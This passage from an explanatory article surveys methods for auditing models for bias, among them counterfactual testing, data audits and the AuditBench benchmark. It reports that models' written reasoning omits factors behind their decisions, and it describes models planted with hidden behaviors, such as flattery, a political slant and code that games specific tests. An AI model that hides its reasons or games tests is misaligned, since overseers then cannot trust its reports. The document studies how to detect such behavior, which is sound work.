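If 70% of group A's values are below 0.5 but only 40% of group B's are, $D$ is at least 0.30.

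The second method, ActivationBias, uses a Mann-Whitney test to compare groups' activations in the last convolutional layers, where the researchers had observed weaker activations for groups with few training images. The test is based on the same quantity as the AUC. The method extends *InsideBias* (2020), which colored 90% of each digit's training images with one main color and tested the networks on digits with evenly distributed colors.

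The third method, WeightBias, uses a second network to predict how a network is biased from its weights, so it doesn't need any images when it examines that network. Its predecessor, *IFBiD*, trained 36,000 digit networks and 48,000 face networks for this purpose. On the digit networks, it told strong from weak color bias with over 99% accuracy and distinguished four levels of bias with over 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. On the face networks, it identified with 90% accuracy which of three ethnic groups a network was biased toward.

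These results show that unbalanced training leaves detectable traces in a network's weights as well as its activations. But the first two methods require images with group labels, and the third requires thousands of similar networks whose bias is already known. None of them can detect bias linked to a factor that nobody has thought to test. Differences in activation don't show how much the network's decisions differ between groups. Serna and colleagues found that detection became steadily less reliable as the training data approached balance, so a mild bias would be the hardest to find.

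## Testing for bias from outputs, and how it compares with looking inside

An auditor can test whether a feature affects a network's decisions by changing that feature in the input and comparing the outputs. She doesn't need the network's weights or activations, so the test works even on commercial models whose makers keep the weights secret. But she has to think of the feature and find a way to change it without changing anything else.

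### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. Suppose the auditor takes 1,000 job applications and gives a hiring model two versions of each, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. These are the results, with invented numbers:

| | Man's version accepted | Man's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's version accepted | 480 | 50 |
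| Woman's version rejected | 20 | 450 |

The model accepts 530 of the women's versions and 500 of the men's, a gap of 3 percentage points. Both versions get the same decision in 930 pairs. In the other 70, the model accepts only the woman's version 50 times and only the man's 20 times.

If the name had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the flips are from an even split:

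$$z = \frac{50 - 20}{\sqrt{50 + 20}} \approx 3.6$$

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 3 times in 10,000. If the auditor had compared 1,000 women with 1,000 different men and found the same acceptance rates, z would be only 1.3, a value chance could easily produce. Testing in pairs is more sensitive because both versions describe the same qualifications, so differences between applicants cancel out.

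But a single flip proves little, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different decisions on two runs. Since 20 flips went in the man's favor, randomness could account for about 20 of the 50 that went in the woman's, and we can't tell from the data which ones.

### Testing many features

Suppose the auditor tests 100 features that have no effect and reports every result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. She should expect about five false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

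The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 100 features would need a p-value below 0.0005. The effect of the name would still pass, but it would fail with 200 features, because the threshold would then be 0.00025. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, not the chance of any false alarm. With 100 tests and a 5% limit, the ten smallest p-values all pass if the largest of them is no more than 0.005.

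A test with a stricter threshold also misses more real biases. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that with 1,600 pairs, if 20% of the decisions flip, an effect must be 3.1 percentage points to have an 80% chance of detection at the ordinary 0.05 threshold, and 4.6 points at a threshold of 0.001. A model could therefore pass such a test with a bias of 2 or 3 points. Biases that barely reach the threshold will also tend to look larger than they are, because chance variation in the sample helped them reach it.

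### What breaks a pair

Changing one feature often changes others. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model write pairs, and many of them didn't isolate the intended feature. The model added accomplishments to make a resume longer, replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a two-year community college degree to make a candidate's school less prestigious, and added decades of work experience to make a candidate seem older. A preference for the longer resume, the more prestigious school or the older candidate could therefore be a preference for better qualifications.

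The researchers had a second language model rate up to 100 pairs for each feature, and dropped the feature if fewer than 75% of its pairs were acceptable. This removed 235 of 556 features, including 167 of the 257 for hiring. To check the ratings, one researcher rated 75 pairs himself on the same five-point scale, and 80% of his ratings were within one point of the model's. That is a loose standard, since one point can separate an acceptable pair from an unacceptable one.

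Some flawed pairs probably got through. In one example of the test for Spanish ability, the new text is "Fluent in Spanish and experienced in bilingual education", which adds teaching experience as well as a language. So part of QwQ-32B's 4-point preference for Spanish speakers could be a preference for experience. Similarly, a name that signals ethnicity can also signal age or social class.

Even a clean pair tests only one way of signaling the feature and one question. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 120 resumes to seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and changed only the name or pronouns. They asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. On average, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same resume, so an auditor who asked only about hiring would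 have concluded that they favored women. But most of the models recommended paying women less. The overall pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar, and the widest for any combination of model and industry was 11 cents. In two models, changing the pronouns produced a pay difference about twice as large as changing the name did.

Gerszberg and colleagues also calculate a bias score by subtracting p-values from 1. The gaps themselves are more informative than this score, because with more resumes the same real gap would usually produce a smaller p-value and so a higher score.

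### Proposing features automatically

An auditor can test only the features on her list, so researchers have tried to generate the list automatically. Arcuschin and colleagues built a system that does this for language models making yes-or-no decisions. It sorts a task's inputs into 10 groups of similar texts and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 texts and suggests features that might influence a decision, with instructions for adding and removing each one. o3 doesn't see the tested model's answers. A smaller model then writes the pairs.

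Testing proceeds in stages, starting with about 200 inputs and doubling the number each time. After each stage, the system applies McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. It stops early if the evidence is strong, and drops a feature if it has less than a 1% chance of becoming significant. These rules save about a third of the cost.

The researchers were looking for biases that a model's written reasoning doesn't disclose, so they excluded any feature that the reasoning cited as a factor in more than 30% of responses. They checked this first on the original inputs and then on the pairs where the decision flipped. This removed some of the largest effects. In one hiring test, candidates who lived in the job's city had an acceptance rate 20 percentage points higher than those in a distant country, but the reasoning always discussed location.

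The system tested six models on 1,336 resumes, 2,500 artificial loan applications and 1,500 artificial university applications. The models were Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Task | Preference | Models with it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women over men | 5 | Claude Sonnet 4, 5.1 points |
| Hiring | Black-sounding names over white-sounding ones | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4, 3.7 points |
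| Hiring | Spanish ability | 1 | QwQ-32B, 4.0 points |
| Loans | Women over men | 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.8 points |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | 2 | Claude Sonnet 4, 6.0 points |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | Claude Sonnet 4, 3.7 points |
| Loans | Correct English | 3 | Gemma 3 27B, 4.8 points |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | Gemma 3 27B, 4.4 points |
| Admissions | Minority applicants over white ones | 4 | Gemma 3 12B, 5.8 points |
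| Admissions | Women over men | 3 | QwQ-32B, 6.0 points |

The 49 findings had effects from 1.5 to 6.0 points, with an average of 3.5. They represent fewer than 49 separate biases, because the same preference is counted again for each model and each way of signaling it. Most concern gender and ethnicity, which any auditor would have tested anyway. The preferences for correct English, formal writing and Spanish are better evidence that the system can find less obvious factors. In hiring, the system found smaller gender and race effects than the gaps of up to 12 points that Karvonen and Marks found with the same resumes. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the difference to the written reasoning that their models produced before deciding.

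Only 33 of the 49 findings have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, but the rest are not necessarily noise. The intervals appear to treat the two versions of each application as separate samples, which makes them wider than intervals that account for the pairing. For Claude Sonnet 4's preference for minority ethnicity, the reported interval is 2.7 to 9.3 points. The p-value from the paired test, about 3 in 10 trillion, implies a much narrower one of roughly 4.4 to 7.6.

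Repeating the search can give different results. Over five runs on loans with Gemma 3 12B, the system found a gender bias every time, preferences for correct English and formal writing four times, and a preference for minority ethnicity only twice. No two runs found opposite preferences. In another check, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply certain preferences without mentioning them, and the system detected 34 of 40. Those instructions told the model to always approve or reject based on the feature, so this result is weak evidence of how often the system detects a 3-point shift.

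The search can test only the features that o3 lists. That list may include ethnicity and writing style because people have written a great deal about both, but it is less likely to include a bias that nobody has described.

### Shortcuts written as small programs

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates a similar search for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and writes each suspected shortcut as a short program that returns true or false. For example, a program might check whether the second of two sentences contains "never". The researchers can then run each program on the whole dataset, which they couldn't do with a description in words.

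They next measure how strongly each feature goes with each label, using the odds ratio:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\text{odds of the label when the feature is present}}{\text{odds of the label when it is absent}}$$

In the MultiNLI data, the odds ratio between "never" and contradiction is 2.86. If a third of the examples without the word are contradictions, the odds of contradiction are 0.5 without the word and 1.43 with it, so about 59% of the examples with the word are contradictions. The researchers use a Benjamini-Hochberg correction when they search for such associations in one part of the data, and keep only those that appear again in another part.

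A feature can be associated with a label in the data without the classifier relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava look at examples where the feature is present but its usual label is wrong, and check whether the classifier still predicts that label unusually often. If it does, they use a language model to rewrite examples to remove the feature without changing the correct answer. They count the feature as a shortcut if removing it sufficiently lowers the classifier's probability for that label.

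| Classifier | Task | Features tested with edits or screened out | Confirmed shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 10 | 9 |
| RoBERTa | Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 10 | 6 |
| BERT and RoBERTa | Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 10 | 10 |
| BERT | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 5 | 0 |
| BERT | Long film reviews (IMDB) | 8 | 0 |

For sentence pairs, the search rediscovered the known clues from negation and from words the sentences share. One feature, which combined words such as "always" in the first sentence with words such as "never" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10.01, but neither classifier relied on it. The zeros for film reviews are also reasonable. A word such as "terrible" goes with negative reviews because it expresses the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. If the edited review is equally negative, a good classifier should still label it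 negative.

The programs can also define groups for last-layer retraining, which normally requires someone to label the spurious feature by hand. On toxic comments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with hand-labeled groups. Groups based on single-word statistics, after the same checks, reached 68.2%. With a different correction method, which trains a separate model on the spurious features, single-word statistics did better than the programs (69.3% against 66.0%).

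When several features occur in the same text, the edits usually remove them together, so the measured effect can exaggerate the role of any one of them. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct answer. The search is also limited to features that a short program can detect, such as word counts or length, so it misses subtle differences in style or topic.

### Searching for groups with high error

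An auditor who has correct answers for the test examples can search for groups in which the network makes unusually many mistakes, without editing any inputs. In the two-hospital example, sorting the errors by hospital and diagnosis would expose the network that reads only the mark.

That works if she already knows which facts to sort by. A wider search produces misleading groups. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are 9,920 ways to define a group by one, two or three of them. Suppose the network is wrong about 10% of patients and none of these facts affects its accuracy. If each group contained ten patients, about 127 groups would have an error rate of 40% or more by chance. The auditor therefore has to check any group with a high error rate on new patients.

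When a dataset has no group labels, researchers can group examples by the network's representations of them. Ravuru and Srivastava describe a 2022 method by Sohoni and colleagues that clusters these representations, then trains the network to do better on the cluster where it performs worst. Someone still has to work out what the examples in each cluster have in common. Other methods use the network's mistakes on its training data as a sign of hidden groups, but they need the network to make enough of them. Ravuru and Srivastava could not use one of these methods on toxic comments because BERT misclassified only 3% of the training examples.

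A high error rate also doesn't show what caused it. For the ducks in long grass, pasting the same bird onto different backgrounds would help show whether the network was relying on water. A counterfactual pair can also show that religion affects loan decisions even if nobody knows which applicants would have repaid, whereas a search for errors needs that information.

### Auditing the data before training

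Researchers can look for possible shortcuts before training a network. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reports on G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that has since been published in *npj Digital Medicine*. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains that G-AUDIT gives each recorded feature two scores.

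Utility measures how much the feature reveals about the answer. If $A$ is the feature, $Y$ is the answer and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, utility is based on

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

For the hospital's mark in the two-hospital data, this is 0.097, which equals the amount by which the mark alone lowered the cross-entropy loss, from 0.533 to 0.436. Drenkow and colleagues then adjust for chance and the number of categories, so their published scores are on a different scale.

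Detectability measures how well a network can predict the feature from the input. When a network could infer the feature from signs of the disease, the researchers train separate networks on patients with and without the disease. A feature is a likely shortcut if it scores high both on detectability and on how much it helps to predict the answer.

They applied the method to a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, some malignant and some benign:

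| Feature | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image size and year probably indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. Even after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions, a network could predict the original height. Skin color had low utility, which means only that it doesn't help predict malignancy in this collection. A network trained on these images could still be less accurate for darker skin, and this method doesn't measure that difference.

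One task was to recognize stigmatizing language about patients in 5,201 extracts from medical records. The clinical department was more useful than race or sex for recognizing two of the three kinds of language. But about 95% of the pediatric patients in these records were Black and all the obstetrics patients were female, so a classifier that relied on the department could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

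To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues add an artificial marker to the data and set how strongly it correlates with the answer. They train a network, then reverse the correlation in the test data. With a marker about as useful for predicting the answer as the image's size or year, the AUC on skin lesions fell by about 0.2. The marker is always perfectly visible, so this result is closer to a worst case than a prediction for real images.

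The researchers also tested the method on 34,386 intensive-care records. The detectability scores agreed well with how accurately a probe could read each feature from a network trained to predict death. Like the probe's results, the scores don't show which features the network uses. *Data AUDIT* (2023) describes an earlier version of the method for images and reports that, in tests on hundreds of trained networks, it reliably identified almost invisible marks that caused bias.

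G-AUDIT can rank only features that someone has recorded. ICT&health gives the example of a clinic that often placed rulers next to skin lesions, so that a network could learn to associate rulers with cancer. The 2025 study's feature list doesn't include rulers, so someone would have to notice and label them before G-AUDIT could rank them. An expert also has to judge the results, because a real symptom can score as high on both measures as a shortcut.

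### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, so an auditor might hope to find the reasons for a decision there. Arcuschin and colleagues compared this reasoning for pairs in which the decision flipped. In one pair, a janitor reported an annual income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the income was suspicious and rejected the loan. When it described him as African American, the model wrote that the income was strong and approved the loan. The model did not give ethnicity as a reason in either case.

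This was typical of the pairs that flipped in that test. The reasoning cited ethnicity as a factor in only 1.7% of them, and in the religion test it cited religion in 12.4%. Repeating the applicant's religion in a summary didn't count, because the researchers were looking for stated reasons. They used a language model to make this distinction, and it agreed with human judges on 84% of 100 sampled responses. When it was wrong, it had more often counted a passing mention as a reason, so the search probably missed some unmentioned biases.

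A language model that omits a factor from its written reasoning isn't necessarily hiding it. The model generates its reasoning one token at a time, and this process doesn't guarantee that the text records the calculations behind the decision. The word "Hindu" might slightly raise the probability of a favorable sentence about the applicant's credit, and that sentence might then make approval more likely. Religion would have affected the decision through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. Concealment would require more, such as an internal signal that religion was the reason and a process that kept it out of the text. Someone who sees only the outputs can't tell which of these happened.

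For most applications, religion also made no difference to the decision, so an explanation that left it out was accurate. Even where the decision flipped, the cause may have been randomness. Researchers can see the systematic effect only by comparing many applications, which the model doesn't do when it explains a single decision.

Many of the factors that affect a model's decisions are still disclosed in its written reasoning. When Arcuschin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on loans, 107 features had statistically significant effects, and 104 of them were disclosed in the reasoning. For QwQ-32B, which has the same base model but further training in reasoning, 96 of 99 were disclosed. Many of these were presumably ordinary financial factors. An auditor can therefore use the reasoning to find factors, but can't rule one out just because it is missing from the reasoning.

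The similar results for the two models also suggest that training in reasoning doesn't necessarily make the text more complete. In earlier work by Chua and Evans, however, reasoning models mentioned an artificial hint in 59% of cases and other models in 7%. A hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" is easier to identify as an influence than a slight preference for formal writing. But the loan comparison covers only one pair of models and one task, and each model had three unmentioned biases.

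### Comparing tools on planted behaviors

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared output-based and internal tools on the same models. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors that it did not readily disclose when asked. Some behaviors were obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appeared only in certain contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

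The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the planted behavior, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
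| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | Output | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Output | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given start to an answer, with a helper model | Output | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Output | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many different prompts and returned all the answers. Without the helper, the auditor often used the tools badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text tool, the auditor never used it. The difference between 35% and 58% therefore comes largely from how the auditor used the tools, and a more capable auditor might need less help.

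The results for internal tools depended on whether the researchers had planted the behavior by training the model on documents describing it or on example conversations. Among the models least resistant to questioning, the five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents, but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. For the more resistant models, the tools lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 points. Changing activations to encourage honesty did especially badly because it often made the models report faults they didn't have, and the auditor then followed false leads.

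Much of the best output-based tool's success also depended on how the models were trained. The tool has a model continue a plain document, so it suits models that learned their behavior from documents, and it reached 86.6% on some of them. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse.

Sometimes an internal tool found relevant evidence that the auditor failed to use. For example, one planted behavior was to write programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor then asked only general questions about puzzles and code. The benchmark therefore measures how well this auditor could use each tool, and may understate what the tool can reveal.

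The researchers planted each behavior in a separate, narrow round of training, which earlier work had found leaves clear traces in a model's activations. A bias that developed gradually from a huge mixture of text, as most do in ordinary training, may be more spread out and harder to find internally. It may also be harder to detect in conversation. A few answers can reveal a tendency to flatter, but a 3-point gap in loan approvals appears only over hundreds or thousands of pairs, which this auditor wasn't set up to run. The comparison is therefore much more informative about finding distinct, describable habits than about finding small statistical biases.

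### What each approach can do that the other can't

Testing outputs measures how much an input feature changes a network's decisions. A probe or a dictionary of learned features can't measure this by itself. After Karvonen and Marks found and edited a direction for race, they still had to run the resumes again to show that the gap had closed. Output tests also give comparable results for networks with completely different designs.

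Output tests work best when the auditor can edit the feature in the input, which is easy for a name on a resume or a tag on an X-ray. No one knows how to change only a patient's race in an X-ray, because no one knows which details of the image reveal it. The auditor could compare matched patients instead, as Badgeley and colleagues did for hip fractures, but the patients may differ in ways that nobody recorded. With access to the network's activations, she could shift each representation along a direction for race and see whether the diagnosis changes. This can also disturb overlapping features, but she doesn't need to know which details of the image reveal race. Internal access also lets engineers remove the feature's influence without retraining the network.

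Testing outputs and looking inside the network can both miss rare features, which may be absent from a sample of images or from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. But an auditor who suspects that a rare mark matters can paste it onto ordinary images and check whether the outputs change.

In one AuditBench case, an internal clue led to an output test. Some of the models expressed skepticism about AI regulation when they discussed specific laws. Using only chat, the auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs on one version. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8. The autoencoder showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and the auditor followed up with questions about AI policy. Two of the output-based tools with a helper model reached 15 of 16 each. For another behavior, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, none of the internal tools helped.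 The tool that had the model write the user's messages revealed it in up to 15 of 16 runs, because the imaginary users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic.
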